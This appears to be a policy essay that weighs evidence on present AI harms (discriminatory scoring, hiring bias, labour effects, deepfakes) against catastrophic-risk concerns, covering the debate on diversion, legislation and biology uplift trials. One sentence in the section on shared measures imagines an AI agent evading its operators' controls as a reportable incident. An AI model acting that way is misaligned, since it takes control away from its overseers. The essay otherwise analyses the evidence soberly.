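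A program that scores people usually learns from records of earlier decisions. If employers in those records rarely hired older applicants, the program can learn to mark applicants down for signs of age, such as an early graduation date, even if nobody programmed it to. It can also mark people down for a postcode or a first name, so the discrimination is hard to spot by checking the data for a forbidden category.

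In the best-known benefits case, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to score childcare benefit claims by their risk of error or fraud. The model used nationality directly, giving higher scores to claimants who lacked Dutch nationality, according to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*. Officials then checked the high-scoring claims without knowing why they had scored highly. Parents who had made small mistakes, such as leaving out a signature, had to repay all the benefit they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, many of whom fell deep into debt. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality discriminatory, and the government resigned in January 2021.

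It is less clear how much of this the model caused. Under a strict reading of the law, which judges upheld for years, one mistake could cost a family its whole benefit. Fraud teams also pursued whole groups of parents because they had used the same childminding agency. The model helped select the victims, but what happened to them resulted from the law and from people's decisions. Selecting claims at random would have been fairer, but it might have ruined just as many families.

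Attribution is even harder in hiring, where applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform of the software company Workday and got a rejection every time. One arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, held that the company could be liable as an agent of the employers who used its screening tools. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim.

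*Mobley v. Workday* could be a very large case. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the period at issue. That figure doesn't measure discrimination, because most people who apply for a job don't get it even when the process is fair. The two rulings decided whom applicants could sue and who could join the case, but not whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies.

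Audits avoid this problem because the researchers control everything except the applicant's identity. In a 2025 audit published in PNAS Nexus, Jiafu An, Difang Huang, Chen Lin and Mingzhu Tai had five language models score about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names. The models gave higher scores to women, and lower scores to Black men, than to other candidates with similar qualifications. If an employer hired everyone above a certain score, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

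In a 2024 audit, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested language models that match résumés to job descriptions. They found a significant preference for white-associated names in 85% of their tests and for women's names in only 11%. The 85% is the share of tests in which a gap appeared, though people often quote it as the size of the bias. A small but consistent preference could produce it. Because this audit and the previous one had opposite results for women, the bias probably depends a good deal on the model and the task, so an employer cannot learn much about one product from an audit of another.

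The models in the 2025 audit seem to be about as biased as the human recruiters they would replace. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies, and reported in 2022 that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by about two percentage points. The comparison is rough because they measured replies rather than hiring.

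So the marginal harm in any one application may be small or even zero. It could be larger for someone who applies for many jobs, because employers that use the same model replace their recruiters' varied prejudices with a single shared one.

### What a focus on general-purpose AI leaves out

The Dutch model could only score benefit claims, so an assessment of general-purpose AI leaves it out, however many people it hurt. Bengio and colleagues cover only general-purpose systems. In 2026 they narrowed their report further, to emerging risks, and dropped bias and privacy, which their 2025 edition had addressed. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose from task-specific AI but focuses mainly on the former. Neither group claims to list every danger, and a minister who treated their reports as complete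 would underestimate discrimination.

Equality and data protection law already apply to software that screens claimants or job applicants, so the limit can be defended in the same way as the Bletchley agenda.

The model used in the Netherlands was crude by the standards of 2026, and its abilities had very little to do with the damage. It did harm because officials trusted it, the penalty was harsh, and parents had no practical way to challenge a decision that nobody could explain to them. Testing the newest models for dangerous capabilities would not help anyone foresee a case like this.

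The boundary between general-purpose AI and specialised software is also becoming arbitrary. Employers can now ask a chatbot to rank applicants, a job that used to need special software. If one employer using a chatbot and another using an older screening program both reject the same woman because of her age, she suffers the same wrong twice, but an assessment of general-purpose AI would cover only the first case.

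### Work

There is little sign so far of mass unemployment, the fear about AI and work that gets the most attention. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in certain occupations where AI can already do many of the tasks, such as writing.

The main evidence about young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published in August 2025 by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. The paper uses monthly payroll records on millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to track employment by age group and by occupations' exposure to AI, starting before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment among older workers in the same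 occupations held steady or grew. The declines were concentrated where people use AI to do a task outright, and were largely absent where they use it as an assistant.

A firm in trouble might cut its junior staff for reasons unrelated to AI, so the economists compared workers within the same firm to cancel out the effect of a bad year for the whole company. They found the same pattern after excluding technology companies, which had overhired during the pandemic.

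Critics doubt that AI is the cause. The decline began soon after ChatGPT appeared, when few employers had reorganised work around it, and coincided with a sharp rise in interest rates. Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution looked at the whole American labour market in October 2025 and found no discernible disruption since ChatGPT's release. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of chatbot use to official records of pay and working hours, and found effects on both very close to zero.

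These results conflict less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs are a small part of the labour force, so they could do badly without moving a national average. The Danish study mainly covers people who already had jobs, while the payroll study suggests that the people who lose out are those firms never hire. The payroll pattern is probably real, but its cause is unsettled. The United Nations panel, writing in July 2026, treats displacement largely as a possible result of failing to invest in skills and labour-market institutions.

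A graduate who gets no job offers cannot tell whether AI is to blame, and so has nothing to report, whereas victims of fraud or deepfakes can at least complain. The loss of entry-level jobs to AI can be seen only in statistics, which cannot be used to identify the people harmed.

Far more people are already managed by software than have lost a job to it. *Algorithmic management* means using software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, for example by setting a driver's route and scoring how fast she completes it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six member countries and reported in 2025 that 90% of American firms used at least one such tool. The average for the four European countries was 79%, and in Japan it was 40%. These figures measure use, not harm. Many of the tools are simple programs without AI, and the survey asked managers rather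 than the workers they manage.

Evidence of injury comes mainly from investigations of single companies. In December 2024, the staff of a US Senate committee chaired by Bernie Sanders reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries in 2023 than the industry average. They also described an internal Amazon study that linked the speed of work to injuries. Amazon called the findings wrong and misleading. If the committee was right, the cause is the pace of work, which managers choose. Software makes a punishing pace easier to enforce because it can detect every pause, but foremen with stopwatches did something similar a century ago.

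AI has also created jobs labelling images and rating chatbots' answers, and some of this work is grim. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned between about $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence, so that OpenAI could teach its systems to recognise such text. Some described lasting distress. Any harm from this work is easy to attribute to AI, because the jobs would not exist without the AI company. It is less clear whether to compare these jobs with better-paid versions of the same work or with the other jobs available in Nairobi.

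Nobody knows how many people work as data labellers. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that between 154 million and 435 million people worldwide do gig work online. The range is this wide mainly because there is little reliable data, and data labellers are an unknown fraction of the total. The Kenyan case proves that bad conditions existed at one contractor, and later accounts from other countries suggest that they existed at others, but there are no reliable figures for the industry's average wage or rate of psychological injury.

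### How firmly each harm is established

The evidence is strongest for sexual deepfakes. AI plainly makes the images, many of them show real people, and in the Grok case the volume rose and fell with the company's decisions. The number of victims is uncertain, but even cautious estimates are large.

On discrimination, the audits show that language models can treat equal candidates unequally, and the Dutch case shows how badly an official system can go wrong. But no one has estimated how many people lose a job or a benefit each year because of biased software, or how many of them a biased official would have turned away instead.

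Fraud has the clearest victims and the largest measured losses, but the evidence linking those losses to AI is the weakest. AI's share of internet fraud could be well below the FBI's figure of 4% or many times higher, depending on how many victims talked to a machine without knowing it. The damage from AI is therefore less than the full $20.9 billion lost to internet fraud, but more than the $5 million attributed to cloned voices.

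The evidence about work is mixed because it covers very different harms. Bad conditions in data labelling and some warehouses are well documented at particular employers. A decline in jobs for young people is a plausible interpretation of good data.

Individual cases of present harm are therefore well documented in all four areas. There is good evidence that the harm from deepfakes is large, and the harm from discrimination is probably large too, but it is unproven that AI itself contributes much to fraud and job losses. Some figures are missing because nobody collected them. The FBI's AI label is new, and no government counts the people whom hiring software has wrongly rejected. Better statistics could make these harms look smaller or much larger, and collecting them would cost very little compared with the losses already on record.

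## Whether attention to catastrophe takes attention from present harms

Critics who make the diversion claim would explain the missing figures on present harms by saying that officials, journalists and donors have given their limited attention to catastrophe. The claim holds only if present harms get less attention than they would have if nobody had warned about extinction. Neglect alone doesn't prove this. The Dutch tax authority was scoring parents by nationality long before most ministers had heard of AI safety, and politicians were slow to notice.

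Nobody can observe a world without warnings about AI catastrophe, so researchers look to opinion surveys, news coverage, grants, research papers and laws for indirect signs that the warnings divert attention from present harms.

### What people believe after reading about extinction

The strongest evidence that attention to catastrophe does not divert attention from present harms concerns individual opinions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a few opening lines. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so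 that differences in tone would not distort the results.

Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If extinction headlines divert concern, people who have just read them should rate immediate harms lower. The table shows how the headlines changed those ratings. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

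| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February 2024 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June 2024 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June 2024 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May 2024 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June 2024 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May 2024 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June 2024 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

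Six of the seven changes run against the claim that attention to catastrophe diverts attention from present harms, although only one of those six is statistically convincing. Participants had clearly taken in the headlines, because reading them raised their rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on the five-point scale.

The exception is the May result for impact, which narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The larger June study, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, did not reproduce it. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. So the headlines may have reduced concern slightly, but a large reduction is unlikely.

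These experiments test concern better than they test priorities. Participants rated each risk on its own scale, so someone could give both extinction and deepfakes a nine without choosing between them. The first two studies also asked people to rank the risks and gave them a petition to sign, which is closer to a real choice, but the article's conclusion rests on the ratings. Participants also read the headlines only once and answered immediately, whereas the public has had more than three years of warnings.

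Hoes was more cautious than the article's title when she told her university's press office that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" occurring at the expense of present ones (University of Zurich, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*). A minister could read the same headlines and remain just as worried about biased software, but still have only one team of testers to assign.

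In response to the article, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the evidence was against the claim that concern about catastrophe diverts attention from present harms, both in individual opinions and in the coalitions that lobby governments. In his view, campaigners for safety and for ethics had often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

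### News, searches, grants and research

News about AI covers societal risks far more often than existential ones. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) classified a sample of articles from 27 countries and found that 50.6% were mainly about societal risks and 7.24% about existential risks. These shares cannot show what the existential stories replaced, or which stories made the front page. A comparison of American outlets in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) is a little more informative. Right-leaning outlets concentrated part of their coverage on AI annihilating humanity or escaping human control, but they gave misinformation nearly the same share of articles as left-leaning outlets did (20.8% against 21.6%).

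In 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the catastrophic-risk side, made an early attempt to test the diversion claim more broadly. He looked at policy, Google searches, social media followers and grants around the time of that spring's extinction warnings. Searches for well-known critics and their organisations mostly held steady or rose. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) relies on Grunewald's comparison in its own analysis of the claim.

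Grunewald admitted that each piece of evidence was weak. The release of ChatGPT had increased interest in almost everything to do with AI, so attention to present harms could have grown even if concern about catastrophe drew some of it away. He tried to account for this with a statistical model. In the model, more searches for existential risk were associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League but fewer about copyright. The model also shows a small drop in searches for "AI ethics", which he did not list among the exceptions. It assumes that nothing unmeasured influences both kinds of search, which is unlikely.

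The evidence on grants is also thin. It covers two foundations and ends only months after the warnings began, and a grant can take that long to approve. DAIR, Gebru's institute, got a slightly larger grant from the Ford Foundation in 2023 than in 2021, but Grunewald found no new grant from the MacArthur Foundation, which had given DAIR $1 million in 2021. He did not compare these sums with donations for work on catastrophe.

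Even a full comparison would not show what donors would otherwise have done with their money. Much of the funding for catastrophic-risk research comes from effective altruists, whose other main causes include global health and farm animal welfare. Without their concern about AI extinction, they would probably have bought more malaria nets rather than paid for audits of hiring software. In that case, the research diverts money from global poverty, which is the trade-off MacAskill conceded. The claim about present harms is more plausible for governments and general-purpose foundations, which might fund either kind of AI work.

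Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking ethics, which had 6.0% in 2025. Silva and Oduro, who are themselves critics of the official ranking of AI risks, argue that safety has overshadowed ethics and shifted political attention away from people AI already harms.

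The number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and their share stayed between 5% and 7%, so the figures do not show that ethics research shrank. Nearly 88% of the papers in 2025 were about neither ethics nor safety, which left safety plenty of room to grow at the expense of ordinary machine-learning research. The share of ethics papers did fall at the large technical conferences, to 4.2%. This could be a sign of diversion, since those conferences are the most prestigious among engineers. However, the proportion of ethics papers that appeared at specialist ethics conferences also fell, from 40% to 32%, so ethics researchers were not retreating to their own events.

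The critics have a stronger case about what safety researchers leave out. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities. About 11% mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. But the number of papers focused on race also rose, from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, and their share of ethics research stayed steady, so there is no sign that safety researchers drew others away from studying racial harm.

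Silva and Oduro found that only 28 safety papers, 1.3% of the total, were on AI control, deception, dangerous-capability tests or biological risk. Most of the rest were about understanding how models work, finding ways to make them misbehave, or training them to behave better. Even allowing for work that researchers publish only online, most "safety" papers are about something other than catastrophe, so their growing number is poor evidence that researchers have turned to extinction risk.

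Safety and ethics also seem to recruit different people. Roytburg and Miller traced chains of co-authors and found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected within five links, compared with 21.5% if the labels had been assigned at random. If safety had grown by converting ethics researchers, the two fields should be more closely connected than this. But the method would miss students who chose a safety doctorate over an ethics one, and most competition for researchers probably happens when students make that choice.

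### What institutions look at

What regulators do matters more to a wrongly rejected job applicant than conference papers do. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that prominent governance initiatives have a "visibility gap", because a focus on speculative catastrophe keeps well-documented harms out of view. Most of them worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They reviewed 167 papers on the risks of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build other products on.

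About 40% of the papers raised concerns about bias, stereotypes or dominant viewpoints. Another 20% dealt with misinformation or with misuse such as fraud and cyberattacks, around 10% with environmental damage, and fewer with extreme scenarios. The researchers contrasted this with the Bletchley summit and the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries negotiated common principles for advanced AI. They concluded that governments and the people who had studied the harms were worried about different things.

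This comparison is limited because it covers academic papers but not what governments wrote. The Bletchley Declaration, for example, lists risks to rights before risks from frontier AI. The academic data are also incomplete, because the database search stopped in July 2023 and excluded books and opinion pieces, where much of the argument about extinction had taken place. Even a complete count of papers would depend partly on how easy each danger is to study. No test for extinction risk is as simple as testing a chatbot for racial bias, which a researcher can do in an afternoon with a list of names.

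Their better argument is about how evidence is produced. They point out that some harms are immediately visible, while others, such as unfair conditions in a data-labelling supply chain, stay hidden until somebody investigates. The lack of evidence could become self-reinforcing. If an agency pays for tests of dangerous capabilities but never surveys rejected job applicants, it will learn a great deal about one risk and almost nothing about the other. The next official assessment can then describe the evidence of discrimination as weak. This explanation fits the gaps in the statistics, though privacy law, company secrecy and lack of interest could also explain them.

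Officials sometimes choose their focus openly. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This shows that one institution narrowed its work. To show that attention to catastrophe took resources from present harms, critics would also need evidence that the same staff or money would otherwise have gone to addressing those harms.

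Hardly anyone has tried to measure whether attention to catastrophic risk diverts institutions from present harms. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) consider the question briefly in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of what happens when people treat AI as human. They compare the visibility gap with the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, and conclude that the experiments are evidence against diversion in individuals' minds but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. That is a fair summary of the evidence three years after Bletchley. Much of the answer is probably in staffing lists, budgets and meeting minutes, and an auditor with access to them could learn more than researchers could from another survey.

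### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues have made the most careful attempt to state the diversion claim as a formal argument. They drew on newspaper articles and blog posts, and reconstructed a premise with four parts. According to this premise, talk of existential risk has the following effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
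3. It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
4. It leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on future AI.

The linking premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, the philosophers ask whether it is real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

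Their reply on investment is convincing. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of doom. It probably also explains much of the interest in those warnings. They answer the point about executives by saying that rich and powerful people dominate policy discussions in many industries, usually by playing down risks.

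They are less convincing about how companies frame the discussion. Their examples include Google's withdrawal of an image generator in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, and a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company's contracts discouraged staff from warning regulators about risks. These cases show that companies dislike embarrassment and want to control information, but reveal little about what company lobbyists tell ministers. A firm could easily fix a biased product in public while asking for rules that apply only to future models.

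On legislation, the philosophers point out that Biden's executive order covered fraud, bias and lost jobs, and that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. These examples count against the claim that lawmakers were preoccupied with catastrophe, but they come from two governments over about a year.

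The reconstruction requires critics to prove more than they need to. As the philosophers wrote it, the premise is false if any one of the four effects is missing, but a critic needs only one effect that is real and takes attention from present harms. The conclusion also treats distraction as all or nothing, although it could easily be partial. Swoboda and colleagues admit that some distraction is possible. For example, removing biased and toxic text from training data helps with present harms, but some people who worry about extinction would expect it to do nothing to reduce that risk.

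They conclude that the diversion claim is "largely unsupported", which is fair for the strong version of the claim. Their evidence shows that attention to present harms continued or grew, but this does not prove that diversion never happens, because attention might have grown faster without the warnings.

One of the seven philosophers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The other six have posts at universities and a military academy. Uuk's job is a reason to check the examples, most of which are easy to check. The bigger problem is that the examples are out of date. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the month the analysis appeared, and said that AI policy should promote American dominance. The revocation removed the order's provisions on both catastrophic risks and present harms.

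### What lawmakers did

Lawmakers have acted against sexual deepfakes. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which the House of Representatives had passed by 409 votes to 2. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. In the European Union, a ban on "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The law that introduced the ban took effect less than seven months after the Grok episode.

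The American midterm elections in November 2026 followed a season of extinction warnings, which began with Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates in both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. This suggests that the warnings did not crowd other subjects out of politics. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few contests beyond some local ones, so the campaign is better evidence of what candidates thought voters cared about than of how people voted.

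Sexual deepfakes are an easy case, however. The victims attract sympathy, hardly anyone defends the apps, and a ban costs most businesses nothing. Protection against discrimination is more expensive because it puts duties on companies whose customers include ordinary employers and banks. If attention to catastrophe, or anything else, were weakening protections for people whom AI harms now, the effect would probably show first in protections against discrimination.

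The European Union has postponed those protections. The AI Act classes software as "high-risk" if it screens job applicants, assesses borrowers or decides on welfare benefits, and requires its makers to manage risks, check their data and allow human oversight. These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the same amendment that banned nudification apps, moved them to 2 December 2027 and set a deadline of 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The National Law Review reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

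When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready, and presented the change as part of a drive to cut costs and make Europe more competitive. It did not give catastrophe as a reason. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, had called for a two-year pause in the Act's duties. They wanted the pause to cover the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, so they were not using one danger as an argument for neglecting the other.

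The duties on general-purpose models, including those concerning systemic risk, had applied since August 2025 and were not postponed. Officials had finished the guidance for the most powerful models on time, or nearly so, while the standards for hiring software were late. A critic could still take this as a sign that work on catastrophic risk had drawn attention away from present harms, but different people did the two jobs. The Commission's AI Office organised the guidance, which independent experts drafted. European standards bodies were responsible for the standards for high-risk systems such as hiring software, and their committees are often slow. Unless the AI Office took experts from those committees, it is hard to see how its work caused the delay.

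California has a similar record. When Newsom vetoed the catastrophic-risk bill in 2024, he worried that it could burden the state's AI companies and hold back innovation. In September 2025 he signed a milder law on the same subject. Two weeks later he vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, saying it was too broad and burdened even businesses with innocuous tools. Together, the three decisions seem to show a governor rejecting bills he considers too burdensome for business, though the two from 2025 alone could suggest that he put catastrophic risk ahead of harm to workers.

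*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that widely shared pictures of the future influence what institutions put on their agendas, fund and regulate. It describes the pictures held by people who fear extinction, by critics of present harms, and by accelerationists, who regard regulation as a threat to innovation and national advantage. Arguments like the accelerationists' keep appearing when protections fall in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento.

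Catastrophic-risk researchers also complain that attention is being diverted from their concerns. Yudkowsky has objected that small, modern problems derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. Both sides may be getting too little attention, but they may be wrong to blame each other for it.

### Shared measures and real competition

Some measures could help with both kinds of danger, which makes diversion less of a worry where governments adopt them. For example, an office that collects reports of AI failures could record both a hiring program that rejects older women and an agent that evades its operators' controls. Whether it records both depends on how the law defines an incident. The EU's AI Act includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights among its "serious incidents", so discrimination can count. The law that Newsom signed in 2025 requires the largest developers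 to report "critical safety incidents", a term that covers matters such as deaths from a loss of control but not a biased hiring program.

Similarly, most companies' own safety policies set triggers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and Silva and Oduro found that most have none for discrimination. But the chipmaker Nvidia's policy covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and refers such cases to an ethics committee, and the AI company Cohere includes discriminatory outcomes among the risks it manages. A procedure designed for catastrophe can therefore also cover discrimination if a company adds a clause and has someone enforce it.

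Audits serve both agendas in a more limited way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics and safety researchers both develop methods for checking AI systems and tracing who is responsible for them. Ethics researchers have produced bias tests and standard documents that describe a model or its data. Safety researchers have worked on risk assessments and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. This work becomes easier if the law gives outsiders a right to inspect AI systems.

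The two kinds of inspection are quite different. An auditor checking whether a benefits program is unfair needs records of real claimants and probably has to interview some of them, while an auditor checking whether a chatbot could help someone make a virus needs biologists and a secure room. Silva and Oduro found that only 0.4% of safety papers use evidence from audits, compared with 4.9% of ethics papers, so few safety researchers have practice in the first kind of inspection. Roytburg and Miller propose a joint benchmark that would require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat groups fairly. That would save some effort, though only for chatbots and similar models.

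Liability, a legal duty to pay for damage, is in principle easier to use against both present harms and catastrophes. If companies had to compensate people their systems harm, they would have a reason to prevent many kinds of failure. But liability works best when victims can identify the harm and the company can afford to pay. Many rejected applicants cannot identify the harm, and no company could pay for a pandemic. The European Commission proposed a directive that might have helped with both kinds of danger by making it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their case. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

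Work on catastrophic risks and work on present harms most plausibly compete where a resource is fixed and both could use it. A biologist who tests chatbots for dangerous advice would not otherwise be studying mortgage decisions, so hiring her takes nobody away from present harms. An engineer who is good at testing AI agents could do either job, and such engineers are scarce. Time can be scarce too, because companies sometimes give outside testers only days with a new model before its release. Testers cannot use the same hours to study both cyberattacks and how the model ranks CVs. The two kinds of work also compete for money when a government sets a total testing budget before dividing it. But if the budget exists only because of fear of catastrophe, there may be no money for testing present harms without that fear.

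The clearest case of competition is still the Bletchley summit's agenda, which unions and campaign groups complained about in 2023. Grunewald counted four discussions about risks, three on subjects related to existential risk and one on democracy, human rights and fairness, and he accepted this as some evidence of crowding out. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally focus on global dangers, just as climate summits spend little time on local air pollution. That may justify the agenda, but the three sessions related to existential risk still took time that could have gone to other subjects.

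Parliaments have limited time too, and a long debate on superintelligence could delay a bill on hiring software by months. The Digital Omnibus is a poor example of this, because the negotiators considered hiring software and gave its makers another sixteen months to comply.

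## How strong the evidence for catastrophic risk is

If the danger of AI catastrophe were imaginary, governments would be wasting any time they spent on it, even if they took none of that time from work on hiring software. In 2023 many critics, including the unions and campaign groups that wrote to Rishi Sunak, called the danger speculative, which was a fair description of most of the evidence then. The word still fits predictions of extinction, but it only partly fits the evidence on biological weapons and no longer fits the evidence on cyberattacks.

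The evidence comes in three grades, and people on both sides tend to mix them up. A *recorded harm* has already happened to somebody, such as a theft of customer data. A *tested capability* is something an AI system has done, or helped a person do, in an experiment, such as getting a high score in a virology exam. An *inference* is a conclusion about future systems, or about what today's systems might do in circumstances that have not yet arisen. A forecast of human extinction is an inference, even when it is based on many test results.

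### Marginal risk and the evidence of 2024

Early studies of AI misuse often didn't test what people could do without AI. In 2023, MIT researchers asked students without scientific training to use chatbots to find out how someone might cause a pandemic. The students collected alarming information within an hour, but the study had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine, so nobody could tell what the chatbots had added. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, later called the study "a cautionary tale".

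*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for assessing the marginal risk of open models, which anyone can download and run without supervision. Marginal risk is the extra risk these models bring compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. The paper argues that a complete study should identify the threat and the attacker, describe the risk and defences that exist without the model, and show how much risk the model adds. It should also consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state its assumptions. A study of scam emails, for example, would check whether filters that stop messages written by people also stop those written by a chatbot.

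Only one of the seven misuse studies they examined did all of this. In their own analysis, they found a low marginal risk from using open models to search software for flaws, because attackers already had automated tools for that, but a considerable marginal risk from sexual deepfakes. On biology, they cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet for finding dangerous information. These findings were close to the critics' position, since they showed considerable marginal risk for a present harm but not for the supposed catastrophes.

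However, as Kapoor and colleagues said, an incomplete study does not show that a risk is low. They left AI takeover out of their analysis, calling such scenarios speculative, and warned that their method could not deal with unforeseen dangers. Their low rating for cyber risk also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Those assumptions were reasonable in early 2024, when models could do far less than they can now.

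### Biological and chemical weapons

There is no public record of a biological or chemical attack in which AI helped someone cause mass casualties. The evidence therefore comes from tests of capabilities, and the results differ greatly between tests of what information people could find and tests of what hands-on tasks they could do.

AI clearly helps people find things out. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave computer-based biology problems to 57 novices, 10 of whom had no scientific background. Novices had up to 13 hours for some problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (margin of error 2.6 to 6.9 times). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores, though that comparison is a little unfair because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.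 The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them.

The laboratory results are much less dramatic. In the largest trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on harmless tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus. They received no training in the techniques. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance.

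So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did get further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. A statistical model that the researchers chose after seeing the data put the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4 times. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would make AI a hindrance, to 2.6, so the trial is good evidence against a tenfold effect but poor evidence against a twofold one.

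Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This makes sense if beginners mostly lack manual skill, which is easier to copy from a video than from a written answer. The forecasters also overestimated how well beginners would do without AI, so the practical obstacles to making a weapon may be larger than experts think. And the trial left out some obstacles, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials.

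A trained biologist might gain more from AI than a beginner would, because she could recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, had scientists and plenty of money, but its biological attacks failed. Nobody can ethically test whether a modern AI model would have changed the outcome. The models in both studies are also well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

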